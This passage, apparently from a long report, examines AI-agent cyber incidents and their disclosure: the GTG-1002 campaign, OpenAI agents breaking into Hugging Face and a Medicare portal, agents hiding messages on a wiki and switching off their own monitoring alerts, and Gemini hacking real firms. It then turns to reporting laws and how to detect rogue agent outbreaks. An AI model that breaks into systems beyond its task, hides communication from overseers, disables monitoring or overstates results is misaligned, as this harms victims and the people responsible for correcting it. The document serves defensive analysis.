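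The 80–90% figure therefore measures labour and is weak evidence of who controlled the campaign. If Claude takes 5,000 actions in a campaign and a person makes five decisions, the person contributes about 0.1% of the events, but any of those five decisions could have ended the campaign.

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic's own threat intelligence chief, Jacob Klein, called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He said that people had built the software framework around Claude, which was the hardest part, and that Claude did not start on the next step until a person had reviewed its list of a target's systems. He estimated that the work would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, which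 also suggested human involvement.

Claude also overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, for example claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work or presenting public information as secret. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some of the exaggeration began with Anthropic. Its announcement described an attack "executed without substantial human intervention" and at first claimed that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Retellings by others varied. The House Committee on Homeland Security used the accurate phrase "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the headline of *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), while Senators Hassan and Ernst wrote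 of "autonomous AI cyberattacks". In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee called the attack the first autonomous AI-powered attack by a nation-state and placed all 30 or so targets in the United States, although Anthropic had described them as global.

Critics mainly complained that they could not check Anthropic's report. It did not name the hacking tools or include indicators of compromise, such as file signatures and internet addresses, which let other organisations search their own networks for the same intruder. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes an offensive security specialist who asked how a response team was supposed to identify an AI agent in its network, the question that matters most for recognizing an outbreak. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack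 but asked how often people had intervened and which tasks ordinary tools could have done.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence, and the security researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had chosen not to publish them. This is normal in the security industry, but it means everyone else has to rely on Anthropic's word. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, later added an entry titled *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but the entry's list of techniques cites a single source throughout, so it is not independent confirmation.

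The complaint about indicators is fair. The Stack contrasts the report with one published a month earlier by the security firm Volexity, which included indicators and explained why it believed another group used language models. Volexity pointed to nonsensical decisions and the campaign's pace and variety, and warned that no single clue would be conclusive. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later matched a year of attacks that Anthropic had investigated to techniques in MITRE's catalogue. This helps defenders know which techniques to expect, but they still need traces they can search for.

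But missing indicators are not evidence that the attack did not happen. Anthropic had the logs of what Claude did and some reason not to invent a story in which its product broke into government agencies, though it also had a reason to make the product sound powerful. The campaign was probably real, and the human role was probably close to what the report describes, but the exact share of the work done by AI is based on records that outsiders have not seen.

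Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get AI models to do things that nobody else could. Palisade's experiments have since weakened that objection, because Claude Opus 4, released four months before the campaign, reliably broke into the easy targets.

### Grading autonomy by three questions

"Autonomous" caused trouble in these cases because it can describe the choice of a goal, the choice of steps or the absence of anyone able to intervene. A report could grade these separately:

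| Grade | Who chose the goal? | Who chose the steps? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person set the task or target | A person or a fixed program | The operator |
| 1 | A person gave a broad aim and the AI chose the targets | The AI, within a plan or approvals set by a person | Only somebody else, such as a cloud company |
| 2 | The AI pursued a goal that nobody gave it | The AI alone | Nobody, at least not readily |

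The four cases come out as follows.

| Case | Goal | Steps | Stopping | Basis for the grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock | 0 | 1 | 0 | The code, and the researchers who wrote it |
| Ransomware paper | 0 | Unknown | 0 | Criminal gangs ran the attacks, with no evidence on AI's part |
| Moltbook | 0 or 1 | 0 to 2, depending on the post | 0 | Ownership records and posting times |
| GTG-1002 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Anthropic's account of its own logs |

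The disputes over all four cases were mostly about the steps. None of the cases came close to an outbreak when judged by whether people could stop the AI. Anthropic, for example, stopped GTG-1002's use of Claude by banning the accounts. The Hugging Face breach, where the claim of autonomy held up, would score 2 for steps but still 0 for stopping.

Adding the grades together would be a mistake. If a criminal points a self-copying agent at a target and then loses control of it, that is an outbreak, with a 0 for the goal and a 2 for stopping. An AI that invents its own goal on a server its operator is watching gets a 2 for the goal and a 0 for stopping, and is far easier to deal with. The grades also don't cover copying, which needs separate evidence.

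"Unknown" must be an allowed grade, because a victim's logs may contain only enough evidence to grade the steps. ESET could have published a grade of 1 for PromptLock's steps and "unknown" for who could stop it, and it would then have had nothing to correct a week later.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore true ones

People often assume that each exaggerated report makes the next warning less credible. Too few public reports of autonomous AI attacks exist to test this directly. Tornado warnings provide much more data, because US forecasters issue thousands of them and most are false alarms.

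The best-known evidence that false alarms weaken later warnings is a 2009 study by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter. They compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of warnings in each area that had been false. After allowing for other differences, such as the tornado's strength, they found that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where that share was one standard deviation higher. They did not observe whether people ignored warnings, so something else about those areas could explain part of the result.

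Later surveys had more mixed results. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. They also found that people's beliefs about the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate or to what they did, which is odd if false alarms discourage action by reducing trust. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people took shelter. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

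Reports that overstate AI autonomy could plausibly make people discount later warnings, and the effect may be large in some settings, but a few bad reports won't necessarily cause it.

Expert responders differ from the public in ways that could make them respond better or worse to warnings after false alarms. Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied 495 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible collisions, nearly half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, and they could judge each alert against their own view of the traffic.

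Even experts can start to disregard warnings when most of them require no action. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, warned that between 85% and 99% of medical device alarms needed no clinical action, and that hospital staff become desensitized and turn them down or off. It had records of 80 deaths in alarm-related incidents over three and a half years.

For AI, the most relevant difference seems to be whether the expert can quickly check a warning against other evidence. A network analyst who receives a report with searchable traces can do so, roughly as the controller can. If the report doesn't name the group, the tools or the companies attacked, the analyst can only decide whether to trust its author. The number of alarms also matters. A nurse may hear hundreds in a shift, while exaggerated public reports about AI come a few times a year, so a security team's own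 monitoring tools probably cause more fatigue than anything ESET or MIT published.

### When the doubters are wrong

Because scepticism about these reports was mostly justified, it is easy to carry too far. Criticising the working paper, Beaumont wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*). He was right that response teams were finding stolen passwords and unpatched devices behind real incidents, but his claim that such ransomware did not exist was too strong. The New York prototype worked, and Infosecurity Magazine's PromptLock article had reported that a criminal used Claude to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware.

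NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that Google also observed other malware using language models in real operations. According to CyberScoop, by September 2026 Anthropic was describing a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations as part of the misuse of Claude it had disrupted. Anyone who concluded from the events of 2025 that an "autonomous" attack always means a person with a script would have misjudged the Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026.

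Past exaggeration should lower a responder's confidence in a report, but it does not always change what the responder should do. Suppose a team would once have given a report of an outbreak a 10% chance of being true, and now gives it 1%. Checking takes 20 hours of work, and ignoring a real outbreak would do harm equivalent to 10,000 hours of work. At 1%, the expected harm from ignoring the report is equivalent to 100 hours, so the team should still check. Checking takes more time than it is expected to save only if the chance falls below 0.2%.

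These numbers are invented, but they show why the missing indicators mattered more than the overstated wording. If a report includes file signatures that a team can search for in one hour instead of 20, the threshold falls to 0.01%, so even a team that thinks the report is almost certainly exaggerated has good reason to search.

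## Why developers and victims may play down the signs

Companies can also mislead responders by reporting too little. In 2026 OpenAI and Google each learned that their agents had broken into or taken over outsiders' systems, and each said nothing publicly for weeks, until journalists took up the story. The companies could stop these agents, so none of the incidents was an outbreak. But they had records that would have explained to the victims what had happened, and reasons not to share them.

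### What a developer stands to lose

A developer that admits its agent entered someone's computers gives the victim evidence for a lawsuit and may attract prosecutors' attention. After OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, the government began considering whether the company had violated Australian law, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Lawyers may also advise against widening an internal investigation, because a court can order the company to hand over whatever it finds.

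Disclosure can also bring new rules. Policy experts said the same breach might lead Australia to toughen the AI laws it was preparing for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026).

A company that is selling shares has a reason to avoid alarming investors, though securities law generally punishes companies for hiding facts that investors would care about. Rivals can use an incident to win over customers, but this matters less if those rivals have had similar incidents. These two motives are plausible guesses, since the reporting on the cases below doesn't link any delay to a share sale or to fear of rivals.

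Developers sometimes gain from making their models sound powerful, as the dispute over GTG-1002 showed. This gives them more reason to report that somebody else misused a model than to report that they lost track of their own agents, which would also make the company look careless.

### What a victim stands to lose

A victim that announces a break-in may lose customers, face lawsuits and look incompetent. Announcing it before fixing the flaw may also attract more intruders, so a short delay is often good practice.

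The law may not require a victim to say anything. European data protection law, for example, requires an organisation to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours, but an agent seeking processors to run on may not access any personal data. A company outside the critical industries could find such an agent, wipe the machine and have no duty to tell anyone, even if a hundred other companies had done the same.

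### How long each company knew

A company doesn't know at first what its agents have done, so it can be keeping quiet for only part of the time between an incident and its disclosure.

| | What happened | When the developer knew | When it told the victim | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | From 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| German wiki | From 11 May | Weeks before 4 September, possibly in June | Unclear | 4 September, from Reuters |
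| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| Google's tests | May | Late July | Date not given | 18 September, after a newspaper asked |

The Hugging Face row gives OpenAI's role in the breach. Hugging Face itself had announced the break-in on 16 July.

### The wiki in OpenAI's August account

Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials learned of the wiki activity weeks before 4 September. If so, they probably knew by 26 August, when the company published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The post does not mention the wiki, but it describes "rare cases" in which agents in training found unapproved ways to work together, often after one of them left a note in an outside system. In an invented example that OpenAI called highly representative, agents hid answers and requests for answers in web addresses listed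 on a shared page.

This is very close to what the agents did on DseWiki. OpenAI classed the wiki activity as misalignment, not a security incident. It also later defended its silence by saying that the activity resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. That is partly true, but nobody who ran a wiki could have learned from the August post that OpenAI's agents might be writing on their site. Stan (2026) argues in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that the company published categories of risk but withheld the specific instances, which is a fair description of the August post.

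A spokesperson also told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on that breach. That explains why the report left it out, but not why OpenAI published nothing about it elsewhere.

After the Hugging Face breach, U.S. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to Ryan, the company refused to answer. His account describes a refusal rather than a false denial, but a refusal gives some reason to suspect that the answer is yes.

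The most serious allegation is that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity and that others, including legal advisers, resisted. Four people told Reuters this, according to the version of the story in The Indian Express. OpenAI replied that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". This denial is narrower than the allegation, because it covers only the legal team and one incident, while the sources described resistance to a wider inquiry, and not only from lawyers. Four sources are enough to take the allegation seriously, but they are anonymous, and people who lose an internal argument about an investigation may sincerely describe the other side as obstructive.

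Retellings made the allegation stronger than it was in the Reuters text. Nolan, for example, writes that unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet.

OpenAI may also have kept quiet out of habit rather than self-interest. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the company's statement, which says that it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. A company with one procedure for break-ins and another for odd model behaviour could routinely put the wiki in the second group. Researchers publish when they understand something, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI later admitted it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report. Habit and self-interest would both have led to silence here, so the silence doesn't help show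 which was the cause.

### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent with reduced safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from an Australian government agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June UTC (early on 19 June in Australia) and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says the agent did not access any patient records.

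Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released to parliament in November to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that this was a mistake and that it was "better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI said its review involved searching about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Some delay is understandable with that many victims to identify and contact.

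That excuse is weaker for this particular month, because Services Australia needed only to know that somebody had found a way to run commands on its server. OpenAI eventually explained this in a few lines of an email. The agency took the portal offline within a day of confirming the flaw. Until then, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it.

OpenAI also told the agency in a way that was easy to miss. It emailed an address for security tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They spent the following working days verifying the flaw and rated the incident's impact as low. The agency told its minister's office after a week. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard after nine days.

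The agency handled the email as a report of a software flaw, although an AI agent had broken into a government system without being told to, which was new in Australia. The email's wording encouraged this, as did the agency's procedures, which ranked incidents by the harm to data. According to a ministerial briefing on 18 September, the breach had no regulatory implications. When the minister's office asked whether anyone had contacted the AI Safety Institute, the agency's security chief replied that the effort so far had gone into verification and repair.

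The agency also wanted to control publication. On 18 September, after OpenAI had announced a new policy on disclosing such incidents, the minister's staff worried that the company would reveal the breach. The security chief wrote that he would seek a commitment that OpenAI would publish nothing without "mutual agreement". The agency had a legitimate reason to wait, since it was still checking its logs and had only just begun fixing the code. But the portal had been offline for three days, which removed the most urgent danger of disclosure, and the staff's messages also show concern about how the news would come out. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach six days later.

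### Google and the "bug bounty"

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during tests by the security firm Irregular. The model's task was to hack a fictional company, which happened to share its name with a real one, and Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two it used login details it had found in a public repository. Each time, it stopped once it had identified the systems as real, according to Sabin (2026), *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

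Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July. Google therefore seems to have been unaware of the break-ins for about two months, then waited another seven weeks before telling the public. It confirmed them on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them that week. Google says it contacted the companies concerned, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Google notified the authorities.

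Google argued that the hacks had caused no harm and did not warrant public disclosure. It compared them to a "bug bounty", according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws under published rules and pays them for what they find, but none of the three companies had invited Gemini. The comparison partly fits, because people who find a flaw normally tell the owner privately first, but it doesn't explain why the public should never hear that a model had attacked the wrong company.

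OpenAI's behaviour in a nearly identical case makes Google's harder to excuse. One of OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website in an Irregular test because a fictional target shared its name. OpenAI had published an account by 5 August, when Willison (2026) noted it in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents from Irregular's tests. Google's model had behaved better than some of the others, so by late summer the company could have admitted its own incident with little embarrassment. Either it really did consider the matter trivial, or it preferred to stay silent anyway.

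### Disclosures that nobody forced

Some disclosures suggest that companies don't hide everything they can. Hugging Face could easily have waited to announce its breach, but it did so within about three days of shutting the intruder out, while it was still checking whether customers had lost data.

OpenAI's quick admission of its role on 21 July is weaker evidence of candour than it seems. Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the attack, and its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. By then, even a company that wanted to hide its role would probably have come forward.

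OpenAI did more than it had to when it let three outside investigators examine the agents' transcripts. They published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and many of its findings were unflattering. But OpenAI set the scope, and the policy researcher Peter Wildeford said the company's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that such investigators depend on the company for future access. Such an inquiry can still be very informative about the events it covers, but it is nearly useless for finding out whether there were others.

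Anthropic reported in July that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. A News relays that Claude Opus 4.7 had continued after suspecting that its target was real, so Anthropic's disclosure was more damaging than Google's, and it came about seven weeks earlier. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, after one of its researchers had resigned over safety. It is unclear whether the resignation influenced the timing.

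The best evidence of OpenAI's candour is that it disclosed incidents outsiders would probably never have found. In October it disclosed that its agents had weakened and switched off alerts in an internal system for monitoring them, although nobody outside the company was harmed (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts*, 2026). Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's late email. Both disclosures came after the row over the wiki, so public pressure may have changed the company's habits.

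Overall, the developers were quicker when somebody else already had the evidence than when only they had it. This fits their incentives, but there are only a handful of cases, and journalists chose most of them because they looked bad. The sample also leaves out every incident that a company has kept quiet.

Even when every victim is notified, keeping the notices private can lead responders to underestimate how often intrusions are escaped tests. In an earlier invented example, 1 in 1,000 AI-driven intrusions was an escaped test, so finding a security-research harness raised the probability of one to only about 0.5%. An investigator would have to estimate the initial rate from public reports. If most cases had stayed private and the true rate were 1 in 100, the same clue would raise the probability to nearly 5%, and asking the AI companies about their own tests would be an obvious early step.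 By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, far more than the number of incidents with a public account.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules require AI developers to report some incidents to a government.

| | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
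| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay" under the Act, and 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

California's definition is narrow. It covers the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of such a catastrophe.

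The wiki, Medicare and Google incidents injured nobody and fall well short of a catastrophe. The provision on deception comes closest to covering the agents that switched off OpenAI's monitoring alerts, though a lawyer would still have to show deception and a materially higher risk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like these. He seems right about most of these events. New York's law will shorten the deadline, but its definition is similar, so it will probably leave the same gap.

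The European rules are broader. Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws protecting fundamental rights. The code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category the Hugging Face breach fits fairly well. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit cleanly as either a security breach or serious harm. OpenAI still sent the European Commission a report on the wiki, but without a date, outsiders can't tell whether the report came before the Reuters story.

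An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so it matters whether these laws cover models that a developer uses only internally. California's law applies from the time a company starts training a sufficiently large model, so an unreleased model can trigger a report. The EU Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, which makes it unclear whether the duty to report covers a model that never goes on the market. OpenAI could not have relied on that exemption alone in July, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, also took part.

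None of the reporting deadlines helps while a developer does not know that the agents are its own. In California, the time runs from discovery, and under the European code it runs from when the developer learns that its model played a part. OpenAI had nothing to report during the nine days before it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. A developer that never searches its old logs may never have anything to report. OpenAI's expensive review gave it more than 100 awkward notices to send, and a less diligent company could have avoided sending them by skipping the review.

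The rules would have helped more in the Medicare case. If a five-day deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, more than three weeks before it emailed. But the report would have gone to a regulator, and Services Australia would have depended on the regulator to pass it on. California keeps these reports out of its public records and plans to publish only anonymised yearly summaries, which would come too late to help a responder recognize an incident in progress.

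OpenAI's voluntary policy of 16 September covers many incidents that the laws miss, and any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing a little more investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require telling an outside party, have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Hugging Face breach would have been a complex case, so the policy sets no deadline for publishing the incidents that other defenders most need to hear about. Kwon has since promised that OpenAI will notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

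All of these rules assume that a developer can find out what its model has done. If an outbreak runs on an open-weight model, the developer might never discover it, and the reporting deadline would not start. In that case, only the owners of the infected machines and the firms that served them would have anything to report.

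## Putting together signals held by clouds, payment firms, AI companies and response teams

The owners of infected machines and the companies whose services rogue agents use would each hold a different piece of the evidence for an outbreak. Suppose a few hundred ownerless agents are running on an open-weight model, some on servers they rent with their own earnings and others on machines they have hijacked. A cloud company notices that nobody has logged in to a customer's account for months. A payment firm notices that the same customer's income never reaches a person. Neither observation is alarming, since a careless business owner could explain both. Someone who had both observations and several more like them might reach a different conclusion, but would first have to collect them from companies that rarely talk to one another.

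| | What it can see | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Who opened an account, who pays, who logs in, which addresses the machines contact | The purpose of the work, and anything on machines outside its network |
| Payment firm or cryptocurrency exchange | Identity documents, where income comes from and where it goes | What the customer's computers are doing |
| AI company | Requests to models on its own servers | Copies of open-weight models running elsewhere |
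| National response team | Victims' reports from many industries | Companies' internal records, and victims who report nothing |

A cloud company is best placed to find out whether anyone still controls an agent, because it can suspend the machine and wait for a complaint. But it rarely looks at what customers run, because they pay partly for privacy. Cloud companies can remove abusive customers when they try. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* counts the servers that criminals use to control hijacked machines, and shows the number falling at several large cloud networks in the second half of 2025. The total across all networks still rose by 24%, to 21,425, so some criminals may have moved to other networks.

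A payment firm will miss an agent that earns and spends only cryptocurrency, at least until the agent exchanges some of it for ordinary money. An AI company would see no sign of an outbreak of agents running on an open-weight model unless some of them also paid for access to a commercial one.

A national computer emergency response team (CERT) collects reports of attacks and passes on warnings. It might notice that a hospital and a car-parts maker have described the same odd break-in, which neither victim could know on its own. But a victim that mistakes an AI agent for an ordinary intruder will report it as one.

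### What keeps the evidence apart

Privacy law and customer contracts limit what a cloud company may reveal about a customer who has done nothing obviously wrong. US banks may not tell outsiders that they have reported a customer to the authorities as suspicious. The AI incident-reporting laws do not help much because they apply to developers, not to cloud or payment firms.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes other barriers that companies met when they worked together against the Conficker worm in 2009. Some members worried that antitrust law, which forbids rivals to collude, could apply to companies that act together against a security threat. One member thought more experts would help the police if they did not fear being drawn into court cases over how they had handled evidence. Firms also had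 a financial reason to keep data private, because a firm that knew which companies had infected machines could sell them a clean-up.

These barriers protect privacy. Nearly everyone whose account looks a little odd is innocent, and a standing pool of their bank and computer records would be a serious intrusion. A workable arrangement would have to share much less than all of that data.

### The Conficker Working Group

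The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched weeks earlier. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 website names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could generate the same list in advance and needed to register only one of the names to send new instructions. Researchers analyzed the worm's code, learned to generate the lists themselves, and set out to register every name first.

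No single organisation could do this, so each contributed what it had:

- SRI International and other research groups analysed the worm's code.
- The registries that run endings such as .com and .info blocked the names.
- ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its fees.
- Microsoft supplied patches and offered $250,000 for information leading to an arrest.
- Georgia Tech stored the data, because competing companies regarded a university as neutral.

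The group collected the data by pointing the blocked domain names at "sinkholes", servers that recorded the address of every infected machine that connected to them. Companies that contributed data could restrict how others used it.

The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to help. On 1 April 2009, when the new version began trying to contact the names, the group had blocked every one. In March, it had missed two or three names through human error. Despite the group's work, the author upgraded nearly a million machines to the new version.

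Almost everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought the Conficker Working Group had kept the worm's author from using it for a major attack, though several also thought the author had not tried very hard. Members called the effort to clean infected machines an "absolute failure". A year after the worm's release, between five and thirteen million computers still had the older versions. The estimate is wide partly because sinkholes count internet addresses, and Dark Reading's *Russia, U.S., and Ukraine are home to highest numbers of Conficker-infected IP* relays a warning that one address may not represent one infection. Old infections can last a long time. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026*, a post from July 2026, describes companies finding long-embedded malware when they monitor their industrial networks for the first time in years.

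The Conficker group cut the worm off from its controllers, but *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) described how it lived on in the machines it had infected. That was still a good result, because a conventional worm can do little without new instructions. An outbreak of AI agents would begin with no controller, and each copy could decide for itself what to do next. Responders would have no operator to cut off, so they would have to remove the agents from infected machines, which the Conficker group failed to do with the worm.

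Responders to a rogue AI outbreak would have some advantages over those who fought the Conficker worm. Far fewer machines can run a large model than can run Windows, and a cloud company can cut off agents that rent its servers by closing their account. Conficker infected computers belonging to millions of separate owners, many of whom never installed updates.

Sinkholes would probably be less useful. They still work well against malware that calls a control server. According to Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, the non-profit Shadowserver has redirected traffic from nearly three million devices infected with BADBOX 2.0 malware. But an agent that runs its own copy of a model doesn't need to call any fixed address, so a sinkhole might record nothing.

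Conficker was also easy to notice. One of SRI's monitoring systems was recording about 3,000 infected computers an hour trying to break in, mostly because of older malware. By the next morning the figure was 115,000. The working group formed more than two months later, when everyone involved already knew what they were fighting. The group is therefore good evidence that rivals can pool resources to contain a known threat, but much weaker evidence that they would pool ambiguous signals to recognize an unknown one.

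### What members criticized

Members told The Rendon Group that they sent information to the US government but rarely got any back. One described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Researchers had recognized the threat by December and January, but staff from the US national response team did not join the members' mailing list until mid-March.

The group fighting the Conficker worm recruited mostly through friendships. This helped it start quickly and made it easier for members to trust each other, but it left out people who could have helped, including a researcher who said "nobody invited us". As the group expanded, its mailing list grew to at least 300 people, and some worried that the worm's author was reading it. The group then split into smaller teams. Nearly everyone interviewed thought the split was necessary, and some recommended that future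 groups do it sooner. Most members were volunteers with other jobs, and many burned out. Several thought two or three paid staff might have prevented some mistakes. One suspected that another piece of malware, Zeus, had grown so large because all the experts were busy with Conficker.

The review is based on interviews with 15 members of the group, who also commented on a draft, so it may overstate the group's success. Its criticisms are more believable for the same reason.

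Some of this has improved. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2026) reports that an international police operation seized 235 servers and obtained 6.4 million stolen credentials. Shadowserver then began sharing some of the data so that defenders could warn the victims. But police share data mainly about crimes they have already identified. The people who would need to share information about an outbreak also know each other less well than the people who fought Conficker did. A bank's fraud analyst may never have met anyone who works on abuse at a cloud company.

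### Combining weak evidence

Likelihood ratios show how much responders could gain by sharing. Suppose five organisations each have one observation about the same cluster of accounts:

- A cloud company finds that nobody has logged in for months.
- A payment firm finds that no income reaches a person.
- An AI company gets requests from the cluster at all hours, with no pauses for human decisions.
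- A second hosting company suspends one of the cluster's servers and gets no complaint.
- A CERT hears from a website owner that the agent will not name whoever runs it.

If the observations are independent and each is six times as likely in an outbreak as otherwise, each one multiplies the odds of an outbreak by six. Five of them multiply the odds by 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776. If the odds were 1 to 100,000 beforehand, they become 7,776 to 100,000.

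| Observations combined | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.006% |
| 2 | 36 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 216 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1,296 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 7,776 | 7.2% |

An organisation with only one observation would be right to ignore it. Someone with all five should investigate much more closely, although the odds are still about 13 to 1 against an outbreak. The last observation raises the probability by more than the first four combined. Companies therefore have little incentive to share first, because they take on the legal risk and the work while the pool is still too small to reveal anything.

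The calculation also assumes that the organisations know they are looking at the same cluster. A cloud company may have 10,000 slightly odd customers and a payment firm another 10,000. If they cannot tell which customers are the same, they can always find two that would look suspicious together. They need a shared identifier, such as a wallet address or a login name. A good match can itself be strong evidence, as when a stolen credential linked OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations.

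Companies can search for matches without exchanging customer records. Each could use a standard formula to turn its identifiers into short codes, called hashes, and send only the hashes to a neutral party. Two identical hashes almost certainly mean the same wallet or the same file. The method is not perfectly private, because anyone with a list of likely identifiers can calculate their hashes and compare. Files that the agents had written themselves would be more useful to match than the files of a popular open-weight model, which would produce many harmless matches.

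### When five observations have one cause

The 7.2% figure is much too high if something harmless tends to cause all five observations together. A forgotten agent, like the one whose owner took a full-time job, would cause all five.

Suppose that 1 in 100 harmless clusters is a forgotten agent of this kind and always produces all five observations. Each observation can still have a likelihood ratio of 6 when taken alone. But all five appear together in about 1% of harmless clusters, instead of the 1 in 7,776 expected if they were independent. The combined ratio is therefore about 99, and the probability of an outbreak is about 0.1%. An analyst who multiplied the five ratios would overstate that probability more than seventyfold.

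The remedy is to look for evidence that a forgotten agent would not produce, such as the same agent's files on a stranger's hijacked machine. If an outbreak would always leave such files and only 1 in 1,000 harmless clusters of any kind would have them, finding them would raise the probability of an outbreak from 0.1% to about 50%. That finding would be stronger evidence than another dozen signs that nobody is paying attention to the agent.

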